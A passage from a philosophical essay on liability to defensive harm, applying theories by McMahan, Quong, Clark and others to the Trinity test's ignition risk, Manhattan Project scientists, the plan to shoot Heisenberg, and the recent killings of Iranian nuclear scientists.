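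This case helps less with Trinity than it first appears to, because shooting any of the riflemen does save the prisoner from a real bullet. A closer parallel is a would-be murderer whose gun has jammed, or a bluffer who waves an unloaded one. Neither puts anyone in danger, yet few people would side with the gunman if the apparent victim fought back. Ferzan argues in *The Bluff* that someone who culpably fakes a threat loses rights just as a real attacker does. McMahan and Helen Frowe reach a similar verdict for a different reason, which is that the bluffer is to blame for creating a situation in which somebody will get hurt once the defender responds.

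Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, separates losing a right from losing the advantages that usually come with it. A right not to be harmed normally brings standing to complain, a claim to compensation, permission to fight back and a claim on other people's help. On Clark's view, people who merely appear to threaten others keep the right but forfeit these advantages. They are therefore not liable, but they have no standing to complain if a defender harms them.

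Suppose a different director at Los Alamos believes there is a one in ten chance that the air will burn, forbids anyone to check, and orders the test anyway. (The German bomb programme may have come closer to this attitude. According to Nautilus, when the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg if he was sure that a chain reaction would stop, he got no clear answer.) A guard learns what the director believes and breaks the director's arm to prevent the test. The air could never have burned, so the guard has saved no one. The director is like the man with the jammed gun, except that he is reckless about people's deaths rather than trying to kill them.

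On the causal and responsibility accounts in their plain form, the guard has wronged the director. That is hard to accept if it means that the director could demand compensation. Clark's proposal avoids this problem because the director would have no standing to demand it. It also explains why Bethe, who knew that the air was safe, could not justify breaking the director's arm as defence. The director would still have his right not to be harmed, and Bethe would have no mistaken belief to excuse him. On Ferzan's view, much depends on whether the director realised that his conduct might lead others to believe he was about to kill them. If he did not, he was reckless about the risk to the atmosphere but not about how his conduct would appear to others.

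Unlike this director or a bluffer, the real physicists asked whether the air would burn and had a good theorist check. The alarm arose because Teller raised an honest question, so it would be perverse to count it against them. The appearance of danger was also faint. On Bolinger's account of reasonable mistakes in self-defence, a social norm about signals helps to settle when a defender may treat someone as a threat. Almost everyone understands a pointed gun as such a signal, but there is no comparable convention for preparing a physics experiment, and the relevant evidence in 1945 consisted of secret calculations that few people could follow. A defender acting on an incomplete rumour could not easily claim that the physicists had signalled a threat.

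This case also tests Quong's moral-status account, because that account allows for liability when a threat is only apparent. But on ignition, Bethe's case for the test depended on a claim about nitrogen and did not treat anyone as lacking a right.

Compton's case is less straightforward. If he really thought there was a risk of nearly three in a million, he needed a justification for imposing it, and he could not simply use the careful driver's. Almost everyone benefits from driving, but an Allied bomb did not obviously benefit people in neutral countries, let alone in Japan. Quong thinks that abnormally risky activities also need a fair arrangement for sharing the burdens, which would be impossible if the world ended. That leaves the lesser-evil justification, that the risk was worth taking to prevent something far worse, such as a Nazi victory. If Compton's evidence supported that justification,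 he would not be liable on Quong's account.

Under Quong's test, Compton's liability depends on what his evidence supported. If the evidence pointed to a much smaller risk, an exaggerated private estimate would not make him liable. His own belief matters a good deal on the culpability account, because recklessness means disregarding a risk one is aware of. The inflated number, which Bethe dismissed as a guess, would therefore count against Compton on that account, but only slightly, because he set a limit and waited to hear whether the calculations met it.

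### Honest mistakes about danger

In 1945 the physicists correctly believed that the first bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. To test Clark's 2026 objection to the moral-status account, we have to suppose that they were wrong. In this hypothetical, they have the same evidence, but the physics is different and the bomb will ignite the atmosphere. Someone who has discovered this can stop the test only by injuring the physicist at the controls.

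That physicist is now liable on the causal account but not on the culpability account, since he has relied in good faith on careful work by the best people available. The responsibility account is harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that McMahan's contrast between the careful driver and the man whose phone secretly triggers a bomb looks more like a difference of degree than of kind, since a rigged phone is not literally unforeseeable. The physicist falls somewhere between these two cases, because someone had told him about this very danger but he had excellent reason to think it was not real. Under Burri's test, an activity is foreseeably risky if people may do it only under duties of care. This points towards liability, because the physicists evidently thought they had a duty to check. The test does not penalise them for checking, since a team that never thought about ignition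 would have had the same duty and failed in it.

On the moral-status account, the physicist is not liable, because his justification relied on the assumption that nobody was in danger and on no assumption about anyone's rights. Clark objects to this exemption.

The burning atmosphere is a poor case for deciding between Clark and Quong. Almost everyone will agree that the physicist may be injured, but saving 2.3 billion lives would justify that as the lesser evil even if he kept all his rights. A fairer test has one life on each side. A quarry manager has searched a valley, found nobody and posted guards, and is about to set off a blast. It will kill a hiker asleep in a hidden cave. Only a climber on the cliff above knows this, and the only way to prevent the blast is to shoot the manager dead. The climber cannot appeal to the lesser evil, or to the prerogative to favour one's own, because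 the hiker is a stranger. If the manager is not liable, the climber must let the hiker die. Yet on Quong's account, a passer-by may kill the homeowner who is about to stab an innocent visitor, although the homeowner's mistake was just as reasonable as the manager's.

Quong can say that the cases differ because the homeowner knows he is attacking someone and can defend doing so only by assuming that this person has fewer claims than other people, while the manager assumes nothing of the kind about the hiker. This is a real difference in how the two men regard others. But both mistakes are ultimately factual. The homeowner is wrong about who is at the door, the manager is wrong about who is in the valley, and neither would go ahead if he knew the truth. It is hard to see why the first mistake should make a man liable to be killed when the second does not. Clark's argument seems stronger on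 this pair of cases.

Quong can also reply that careful blasting may be like careful driving. If everyone benefits from quarries, perhaps nobody has a right against blasting done with proper precautions, in which case the manager does not threaten the hiker's rights. This might justify Quong's verdict on the manager. It would do little to excuse the physicist in the altered Trinity case, because the first atomic explosion was not part of an established practice whose risks and benefits everyone shared. The moral-status account would therefore have to excuse him solely because he made no mistake about rights.

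This verdict on the altered case is less troubling in practice because a burning atmosphere would endanger everyone, including whoever steps in. The climber has no prerogative because his own life is not in danger. Here, Quong's prerogative would allow anyone on Earth to defend themselves against the physicist, whether or not the physicist is liable. The account's gap for outsiders matters most when a risk falls on only some people, as with a local explosion or a laboratory leak that others can contain.

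Clark concludes from his objections that the most plausible interpretation of treating people "as if" they lack rights supports Thomson's causal account. On this interpretation, if an act will in fact kill people who have a right not to be killed, the agent treats them as if they had no such right, whatever the agent believes. This handles the quarry manager case well, but it also means that two teams of physicists could ask the same questions, make the same calculations and take the same precautions, and only one of them would be liable, because of a difference in how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured when the bomb went off.

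## Scientists who built the atomic bomb because they thought it justified

The physicists who checked whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere were trying to rule out a danger that nobody wanted, but the bomb was designed to be dangerous. Its makers knew it could destroy a city, and those who defended their work argued that the circumstances justified building it. Whether the makers were liable to defensive harm depends on their reasons, which changed between 1939 and 1945, and on their responsibility for other people's decision to use the bomb.

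### From a German bomb to the war with Japan

Fear of Germany first motivated the scientists. At the end of 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could turn uranium into much lighter elements, and physicists soon realised that its nuclei were splitting. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might try to build extremely powerful bombs. Albert Einstein signed the letter, which is dated 2 August 1939. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb that an aircraft could carry. Nagamiya (2026) writes in *The Atomic Bomb* that opposition to Nazi Germany motivated many British and American physicists, particularly the many Jewish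 scientists on the project.

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1943. Germany had excellent physicists, and its government would presumably have used any weapon they gave it. The German programme had not got very far, but the Allies knew little about its progress. By late autumn 1944, according to Nagamiya, it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

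The remaining aim, ending the war with Japan, required a different justification. A bomb built in case Germany had one might have served as a deterrent without being detonated. To make Japan surrender, the United States would have to drop the bomb or at least demonstrate it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944. He had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and he saw no reason to stay once he no longer feared this. Nagamiya names him as the only scientist who formally resigned at that point.

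At the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, other scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany under the Nazis, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. The Franck Report, which the committee completed on 11 June 1945, argued against an unannounced attack on Japan but did not call for anyone to stop working on the bomb. Five days later, the government's scientific advisory panel, consisting of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, said it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

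Szilard then drafted *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, which asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard never submitted this version, and rewrote it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after Trinity. It is usually said to have been signed by Szilard and 69 others, though the Atomic Archive's transcription gives 68 signatures.

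Szilard and his co-signers recalled their fear of an atomic attack on the United States, against which "her only defense might lie in a counterattack". Germany's defeat had removed that danger. They now asked the President not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, they accepted that the United States might "in certain circumstances, find itself forced" to use atomic bombs.

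In a covering letter of 4 July 1945 to colleagues at other sites, Szilard noted that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that scientists who kept silent would have less excuse than the Germans. He wrote to Edward Teller the same day that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations", and conceded that there were many arguments from expediency on both sides. General Leslie Groves, the project's military director, blocked the petition. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

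Most of the project's scientists neither resigned nor signed a protest. When the Chicago laboratory surveyed 150 of its scientists on 12 July, about 40% opposed using the bomb against Japan or had doubts about it. But Chicago was the centre of dissent, so opinion at Los Alamos may have differed. Staying is also weak evidence of what a scientist believed, because some may have concluded that the bomb would end the war, while others may have carried on with a job they found absorbing.

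Luis Alvarez, Robert Serber and Philip Morrison, who all stayed, wrote a letter to Ryokichi Sagane, a Japanese physicist who had worked at Berkeley. They attached copies to instrument canisters that fell near Nagasaki on the day of the bombing. In the letter they regretted this use of their science, but urged Sagane to tell Japan's army leaders that more bombs would follow unless Japan surrendered. Sagane did not read it until months after the war.

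### Supplying a weapon that others use

The government decided to use the bomb, and airmen dropped it. The scientists were indirect threateners, people who contribute to a threat that someone else poses directly. Some philosophers, including David Rodin and Adil Haque, have argued that only direct threateners are liable, or at least that only they are liable to lethal force.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with a case called Arrows. Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison, and Andy fires them at a victim, who can save herself only by shooting Annabel or Annika. It is hard to believe that this would be wrong, because the women seem morally on a par with Andy. Defenders of the restriction can reply that suppliers are liable too if they work together with the killer. But this exception would cover much of the Manhattan Project, in which scientists and soldiers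 worked together on a weapon for the army to use.

Kai Draper's work suggests a narrower defence for suppliers. Suppose a man threatens to kill you unless you give him the code to a safe containing his gun, which he will use to murder someone else. Giving him the code seems easier to justify than shooting the other person yourself under the same threat. If people who are justified in causing harm are not liable, some people who enable a killing keep rights they would have lost by killing the victim themselves. A physicist in 1943 could have made a similar argument, since giving an elected government a bomb as insurance against Hitler is easier to justify than dropping one on a city. The argument was much weaker by June 1945, when the only attack anyone was considering was on Japan.

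Suppliers often say that they contributed very little, or that someone else would have done the same work. This was true of most people on the Manhattan Project, which employed roughly 130,000 at its peak. In the Bathtub thought experiment, a man holds his victim down in a bath while 110 helpers, attracted by a $20 reward, each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so he would still die if any one helper went home. Yet it seems permissible for him to kill at least one of the helpers if he has no other way to escape. If so, a person can be liable for a contribution that is tiny and replaceable.

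Cécile Fabre and McMahan nonetheless think that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to lethal force. This assumes that causal contributions come in degrees, which some philosophers doubt, and that the degree affects liability. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, scales liability to responsibility instead. On this proposal, people who reasonably but mistakenly think they may impose a risk are liable only to

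harm risked × degree of responsibility.

Harming someone beyond what they are liable to needs a lesser-evil justification. If death counts as 100 units of harm and a careful driver is one-tenth responsible for threatening a pedestrian's life, the driver is liable to 10 units, and a pedestrian who kills the driver must justify the other 90 as the lesser evil. For a scientist who risks contributing to 100,000 deaths, the same calculation gives a figure equivalent to ten deaths even if the scientist's share of responsibility is only one in 10,000. A small share of responsibility therefore offers less protection from liability when the possible harm is so large.

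Replaceability is a better argument against using force than against liability. Harming one scientist protects nobody if the others can finish the work, and the work continued after Rotblat left. A Japanese agent who abducted a chemist from the Chicago laboratory in July 1945 would almost certainly have saved no one, because the project already had most of what it needed for the first two bombs. Internalists such as McMahan would say that the chemist was not liable to be abducted, because abducting her would have been pointless. Some externalists would say that she could be liable, but that the agent would still be wrong to abduct her.

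Los Alamos made two kinds of bomb. The one dropped on Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used explosives to compress plutonium. On the "local" view, people are liable only to harms that avert threats they contributed to, so a specialist who had worked only on the plutonium bomb would not be liable to a harm that would save Hiroshima. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case, adapted from Tadros, that counts against this view. Two people separately hire hit men to kill Wayne, and both killers arrive at once. Wayne can survive only by using each client as a shield against the other client's killer. Most people would think he may do so, although neither client contributed to the threat he or she would block. But if people can be liable without contributing to a threat, it is hard to explain why they are not liable to harms that would avert all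 sorts of distant threats.

Someone can also take part in a project without affecting it. In the hypothetical case Redundant Lookout, Bob is the lookout for a bank robbery that would have gone ahead without him, and he falls asleep at once. The robbers threaten to kill a witness, and a passer-by can scare them off only by shooting Bob. Bazargan argues that Bob can be liable, even though he made no difference to the robbery, because he intended to do his part in it.

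On this view, a scientist's liability depends partly on which project the scientist meant to join. Many workers at the uranium and plutonium plants did not know they were helping to make a bomb, so they did not intend to take part in a bombing. A physicist might have joined in 1943 to forestall Hitler and continued in 1945 to help defeat Japan. Rotblat withdrew before making that change. Szilard is harder to classify, since he remained on the staff while trying to prevent the attack. Unlike Bob, he did not share the project's final aim, but his petition could not undo the large contribution he had already made.

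### The dispute over Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The scientists' liability also depends on whether the bombings were justified. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of deaths by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

The usual defence is that the bombs ended the war and so prevented many more deaths. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued in 1947 that invading Japan might have caused more than a million American casualties, and that the bombings were the least abhorrent choice. Japan had kept fighting after incendiary raids burned many of its cities, and Nagamiya reports that American planners expected a long and costly campaign. A longer war would also have killed more Japanese civilians and more people elsewhere in Asia. Japan accepted the Allied terms within a week of the second bomb.

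Some critics dispute these factual claims, arguing that a demonstration, an explicit warning or clearer surrender terms might have ended the war with far fewer deaths. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, which makes it difficult to know how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. If a less harmful method would have worked well enough, the bombings failed the necessity requirement. The signers of the 17 July petition made a similar case. They objected to using the bomb before Japan had refused published terms but did not rule it out afterwards.

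Other critics would object even if the bombings saved lives. An essay in Public Discourse (2011) rejects the lesser-evil defence of Truman's decision on the ground that Christian moral teaching never permits people to choose a lesser evil. A secular objection is that the bombings killed civilians as a means. When an engineer turns a trolley away from five people, the death of the workman on the side track does nothing to save them, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima was supposed to shock Japan into surrendering. Defenders reply that the cities contained military targets, but Nagamiya notes that the planners favoured cities that had escaped heavy bombing, partly because these would reveal the effects of the new weapon. That makes it harder to regard their destruction as a mere side effect.

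### The same scientist in 1943 and June 1945

Suppose a physicist joins Los Alamos in 1943 because she fears a German bomb. In June 1945 she is still there, knows that Germany never had one, and hopes that her work will end the war with Japan. Her work in both years contributes to the bombings. The four accounts give these verdicts, setting aside disputes about indirect threats:

| Account | If the bombings were justified | If the bombings were not justified |
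|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Not liable | Not liable in 1943; liable in 1945 if she was to blame for continuing |
| Causal | Disputed | Liable in both years |
| Responsibility | Not liable, according to McMahan | Liable in both years |
| Moral-status | Not liable if her evidence supported the justification | Not liable in 1943; disputed in 1945 |

If the bombings were wrong, she is liable on the responsibility account despite her good evidence in 1943. She knew she was helping to make an extremely destructive weapon, and there was no German bomb for it to deter. Being blameless would only reduce how much harm she is liable to.

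The change in the evidence matters more on the culpability account. By June 1945, she knew that her original reason for joining no longer applied. She probably knew little about Japan's military position or its diplomacy, and trusting the government about them was not obviously reckless. But if she never considered whether there was still a good reason to continue, she was arguably negligent. Negligence would make her culpable on Quong's description of the account, though it is not on Ferzan's list. The four members of the advisory panel had a weaker claim to ignorance, because the government had asked them about the alternatives.

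Even if the bombings were justified as the lesser evil, the people of Hiroshima had not lost their right to life. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who justifiably threatens such people is liable. In a variation on the trolley case, the workman on the side track can save himself by killing the engineer with a grenade before the engineer diverts the trolley toward him. Uwe Steinhoff, among others, thinks the engineer is liable, noting that the workman would be owed compensation if he were hurt. This argument is not decisive. Homeowners are owed compensation when the state demolishes their houses to build a road, but it does not follow that they may stop the demolition by force.

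McMahan, Quong and Frowe all deny that the engineer is liable, but they disagree about what the workman may do. Quong thinks he may kill the engineer, at least when doing so would not prevent the rescue of the five. McMahan would allow him to jam the switch harmlessly, but not to kill. Frowe allows neither. If the bombings were justified, a resident of Hiroshima who could have stopped the attack by killing one of the scientists would have been in much the same position as the workman.

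### Mistaken beliefs about the lesser evil

The hardest case for Quong's moral-status account is a scientist who sincerely but wrongly believed that the bombings were the lesser evil. As Clark objects, the account seems to exempt her from liability because she never denied that the people of Hiroshima had rights.

In another of Christie's trolley cases, Albert believes that a trolley is about to kill five people, so he diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill Betty. In fact, an obstacle on the main track would have stopped the trolley, and Albert would have seen it if he had looked properly. A scientist who kept working on the bomb in 1945 because she believed it was the lesser evil, without asking whether it was still needed, would have made a similar mistake.

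The best reply to this example extends Quong's explanation of why reckless drivers are liable. He argues that their driving could be permissible only if the people at risk were liable to the harm, and he could say the same about Albert's act, because Albert's evidence does not justify diverting the trolley. Christie objects that Albert's act could also have been permissible if the five really had been in danger. If we can imagine that Betty has lost her rights, it seems arbitrary not to imagine that the five are in danger.

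Quong can answer that the comparison is not arbitrary, because it follows his own method for testing whether a justification depends on someone's being liable. He removes only the evidence of liability and holds the other facts constant. Here, we keep Albert's evidence about the five constant and change only what we suppose about Betty's rights. Given that evidence, the act could be permissible only if Betty had no right against it. Albert is therefore liable, and so is a scientist whose evidence did not support her belief that the bombings were the lesser evil.

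The reply can also cover scientists who were right about the facts but wrong about what those facts justified. Quong describes a liable person as acting as if others have fewer rights "or less stringent rights". Someone who would kill 100,000 civilians to save slightly more soldiers accepts that the civilians have rights but gives those rights too little weight. Quong's formal definition refers only to lacking a right, so he would have to read it broadly, perhaps by saying that this person treats the civilians as lacking a right as strong as the one they have.

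This leaves people whose evidence supported a lesser-evil justification even though the facts did not. The physicist of 1943 is a good example if her evidence supported building a bomb as a precaution against Germany. Whether she still is in June 1945 depends on what she could reasonably believe about the alternatives to bombing Japan. Quong has to accept that such a person is not liable. As with the burning atmosphere, this exemption would make little practical difference, because saving a city would justify injuring one physicist as the lesser evil.

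The exemption is still hard to reconcile with Quong's verdict on the mistaken homeowner. The scientist helps to kill people she knows are innocent, and she too is mistaken about whether the killing is justified. If the homeowner can lose his protection through a reasonable mistake, it is not clear why she should keep hers merely because she recognised her victims' rights before deciding to override them. The reply to Clark works for careless scientists and those who undervalue other people's rights, but it does not resolve this difficulty.

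## Scientists as targets: Heisenberg in 1944 and Iran's nuclear researchers

Fear of a German bomb led some Allied physicists to consider stopping their German colleagues as well as outpacing them. In the autumn of 1942, Victor Weisskopf talked to Hans Bethe about Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most eminent physicist. Weisskopf then wrote to Oppenheimer that the best course was to have Heisenberg kidnapped in Switzerland. Two years later, an American agent sat in a Zurich lecture hall with orders to shoot Heisenberg if a German bomb seemed near. Few people would deny that a physicist building a bomb for Hitler could have been liable to defensive harm, but it is much less obvious that anyone was permitted to shoot him.

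### Moe Berg in Zurich

Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, regards such plots as products of desperation. By Tobey's account, officials ignored the kidnapping idea until the physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, bringing a rough sketch that Heisenberg had given him two years earlier. The sketch most likely showed a reactor. Oppenheimer formally assured General Groves that it did not show a workable weapon, but Groves still took it as evidence of a German bomb programme. He turned to the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, which planned to kidnap Heisenberg but later dropped the idea.

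In November 1944, the OSS learned that Heisenberg would be lecturing in Zurich the next month. It sent Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher with a law degree and a gift for languages. Accounts of Berg's orders differ. According to Tobey, he was to put Heisenberg out of action if there was evidence that the German bomb was nearly complete. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, any indication that the Germans were working on a bomb would have been enough. Berg apparently had to decide alone.

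Berg was poorly qualified to do so. The museum calls him fluent in German, but his biographer Nicholas Dawidoff, cited in Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover*, thought his German was rusty. He also had no formal education in physics. On 18 December, Heisenberg spoke about an unrelated topic. Dawidoff thinks Berg probably watched the faces of the physicists around him, none of whom looked alarmed. Berg did not shoot. Later that week, he went to a dinner for Heisenberg and heard him lament that Germany would lose the war, which effectively ended American interest in killing Heisenberg.

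Berg was right about the bomb. By 1944, intelligence from the Alsos mission, the Allied investigation of German science, already suggested that the danger was small. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) presents a February 1942 talk that shows Heisenberg understood the basics of how to obtain material for a bomb. But in the last weeks of the war, German physicists were still struggling to achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's team in Chicago had managed in December 1942.

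Heisenberg's motives remain disputed. He told Nazi officials in February 1942 that splitting uranium could produce "an explosive of quite unimaginable force". In *An Explosive of Quite Unimaginable Force*, Noll (2013) considers whether he nevertheless obstructed the research. Historians also disagree about why he raised the subject of atomic weapons with Bohr in 1941. He may have wanted to warn Bohr about a German bomb, to discourage the Allies from building their own, or simply to discuss the physics.

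Heisenberg's motives matter most on the culpability account, because if he was quietly holding the project back, he would not be to blame for a threat he was trying to prevent. On the causal and responsibility accounts, it matters more that no German bomb was on the way, so in December 1944 he was a merely apparent threat as far as a bomb was concerned.

### Eighty years of targeting scientists

The Berg mission was an early case of a practice that continues today. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark report nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep adversaries from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel are alleged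 to have carried out the most attacks, and since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it. It may even make a government more determined to get nuclear weapons, especially if the public comes to see the dead as martyrs. At an earlier seminar hosted by NDISC, a security studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark counted 48 killings, which she said was not many if the strategy worked but a lot if it did not.

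Counting cases cannot settle whether the killings worked, because nobody knows how fast the programmes would have moved without them. Tobey reaches a similar conclusion from how such programmes operate. They involve hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to attempt a bomb can usually survive the loss of several. He thinks the US Army could very likely have replaced even Groves. The killings also create problems for the states that carry them out. The targeted government can refuse to identify its nuclear staff to international inspectors, arguing that this would expose the staff to attack. Its programme is likely to become more secretive, negotiations become harder, and the government may retaliate.

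### The killings in Iran

Between 2007 and early 2025, attackers killed ten scientists involved in Iran's nuclear programme. On 13 June 2025, Israel launched a much larger operation, which is believed to have killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Jordan and Whitlark point out that, in a departure from earlier practice, Israel killed many scientists while also bombing nuclear sites, and immediately acknowledged doing so.

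According to a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by Jewish World Review, Israeli analysts listed Iran's 100 most important nuclear scientists and narrowed the list to about a dozen targets. The *Post* and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties, which The Jerusalem Post reports as deaths. One strike killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that another strike was aimed at a scientist but killed his son.

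A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reported in mid-June that Washington and Tehran had agreed on a deal to halt the fighting. *We’ll Go No More Enriching*, an essay by the defence analyst Dino Garner for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports that by then about twenty nuclear scientists had been killed since June 2025. The 2026 strikes also killed the head of the organisation that Garner says was running the surviving weapons work.

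Garner argues that the killings have worked, at least for now. Perhaps a dozen people understood how the parts of the weapons programme fitted together, their average age was sixty, and Iran will need years to replace what they knew. But he accepts that Iran could eventually recover this knowledge, or recover it sooner with foreign help. It might also build a cruder weapon that required less of their expertise. More than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained in the country without international monitoring.

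The American government's statements make it hard to judge how long the first campaign delayed Iran's nuclear program. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) points out that the government said after the June 2025 strikes that Iran's key nuclear facilities had been "obliterated", yet President Trump justified the 2026 war by claiming that Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat. If it had, the earlier killings and bombing had delayed that threat by about eight months.

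Iran's government has since treated the dead scientists as Jordan and Whitlark expected. The state broadcaster Press TV honoured those killed in both wars as martyrs in *National Elites Day* (2026). This is better evidence of how the government wants Iranians to feel than of how they actually feel.

### The legal dispute

Lawyers treat Israel's right to start the fighting and the lawfulness of targeting scientists during it as separate questions. On the first, Nicholas Tsagourias defends Israel in *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), published in Articles of War. He argues that an attack can count as imminent when a state has its last window of opportunity to prevent it, since a country cannot usefully defend itself after a nuclear strike. In a statement on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, scholars denied that Israel had a valid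 claim of self-defence. They cited the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who acknowledged days after the attack began that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* says the state that uses force must show that the threat was imminent.

The law of war lets an enemy attack members of the armed forces at almost any time, but civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under an influential 2009 interpretation by the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian's act meets that standard only if it is likely to harm military operations or protected people, causes the harm directly, and is designed to do so in support of one side against the other.

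The dispute is mostly about directness. The Red Cross requires the act to cause the harm in a single step, so it normally counts weapons research as indirect participation. Michael Schmitt took part in the expert meetings behind this interpretation. In *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), he recalls that some participants doubted whether it could hold in extreme cases, and gave the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Schmitt would ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force, and in doubtful cases would lean towards finding direct participation. Based on public information, he is inclined to think the Israeli attacks complied with the law of armed conflict, but he says he lacks the facts to be sure.

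Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann argue in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that the deliberate killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 was a war crime. Having found no confirmation that the scientists belonged to the armed forces, they regard them as civilians. They describe the American position, which would allow attacks on key weapons scientists, as a minority view.

Tsagourias thinks the scientists were participating directly in hostilities, partly because their expertise was hard to replace. But Jordan and Whitlark note that Iran may have thousands more scientists. If those killed were replaceable, the legal argument for targeting them is weaker, and so is the claim that killing them would prevent a bomb.

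Being a lawful target is also different from being morally liable. The rules on targeting apply equally to both sides, so a test that made Heisenberg a lawful target would also have made Oppenheimer one, whichever of them had the better cause. Schmitt thinks that a scientist whose government forces him to work on a bomb still participates directly, but on the culpability account that scientist might not be liable. Hecker and Milani note in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iran's nuclear scientists have faced intimidation and prison from their own government.

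### Meisels on scientists and civilian immunity

The political theorist Tamar Meisels makes the fullest moral case for treating some scientists as legitimate targets. In *Assassination* (2014), she accepts that scientists are legally civilians and that there are powerful moral arguments against assassination. But many theories of just war already extend combatant status, in part, to civilians who unjustly threaten others or are responsible for such threats. Arms factories and their workers do not have absolute protection. Meisels concludes that scientists who help to make weapons may in some cases be morally liable to direct harm, in addition to the risk they already bear under the law of becoming collateral damage in an attack on a military target.

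The analogy with arms workers is fairly strong, since a physicist who designs a bomb seems at least as closely connected to the threat as someone who assembles shells. But it may not be enough to justify the killings in Iran. In Michael Walzer's well-known account, an enemy may attack munitions workers in the factory but not at home, and Israel killed many of the scientists in their homes. A defender of the strikes could answer that a designer's knowledge is useful wherever the designer is. The military experts at the Red Cross meetings similarly rejected the idea that people who assemble roadside bombs regain protection by leaving the workshop.

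Meisels's argument also requires that the threat be unjust. An Iranian physicist might believe that a bomb would serve only to deter Israel, as Rotblat once thought an Allied bomb would deter Germany. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on evidence about the Iranian government's intentions, which the physicist may not have.

Defenders of civilian immunity reply that people who cannot fight back deserve protection however much they contribute to a threat. They also ask whether we would accept our enemies following the same rule. Tobey thinks the world would be more dangerous and less just if every country felt entitled to kill foreigners who advanced their own countries' military capabilities. *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science* (Qaiumzadeh, 2025) warns that the precedent could extend to AI researchers in Silicon Valley, quantum physicists in Beijing or geneticists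 in Berlin.

These are good reasons to keep a strict rule, but they do not show that scientists are never liable. Meisels could be right about a particular bomb designer even if no government should have the authority to act on her conclusion.

Other critics object to assassination itself. Michael Gross, in *Assassination and Targeted Killing* (2006), argues that outside war, killing a named person without due process is extrajudicial execution. He suggests judicial review or a trial in the person's absence, though he cites Meisels's objection that either would be hard to do consistently.

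Garren (2016), in *Science Under the Gun*, criticises the killings of Iranian scientists up to 2012. He argues that a state may use force short of war only when war itself would be justified. He thinks war against Iran was not justified, because Iran was years away from being able to make a bomb and nobody knew whether it intended to build or use one. He also asks why, if a state may kill scientists to prevent a merely possible attack, it may not kill their spouses and children, or the drivers who deliver materials, if that would work better. Meisels can answer that the families are not liable because they contribute nothing to the threat, but the drivers are harder to exclude. Garren does allow that a scientist can lose immunity. He thinks Oppenheimer took a direct part in the Second World War, and that Iranian scientists would have been doing the same if they had been building a bomb for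 likely use against the United States during a just war.

### Why liability would not have been enough

If Meisels is right and Heisenberg was doing his best to build a bomb for Hitler, Heisenberg might have been liable to be killed. Berg would still have needed to meet several other conditions before he could permissibly shoot him.

One was necessity. Berg's orders partly reflected this, since he was to spare Heisenberg if there was no sign of a bomb. If the signs were ambiguous, he could keep listening. Heisenberg's host in Zurich was an OSS source, and the dinner later that week gave Berg an easy second chance to learn more. The OSS had also considered kidnapping Heisenberg, but its plan was so dangerous that he might well not have survived.

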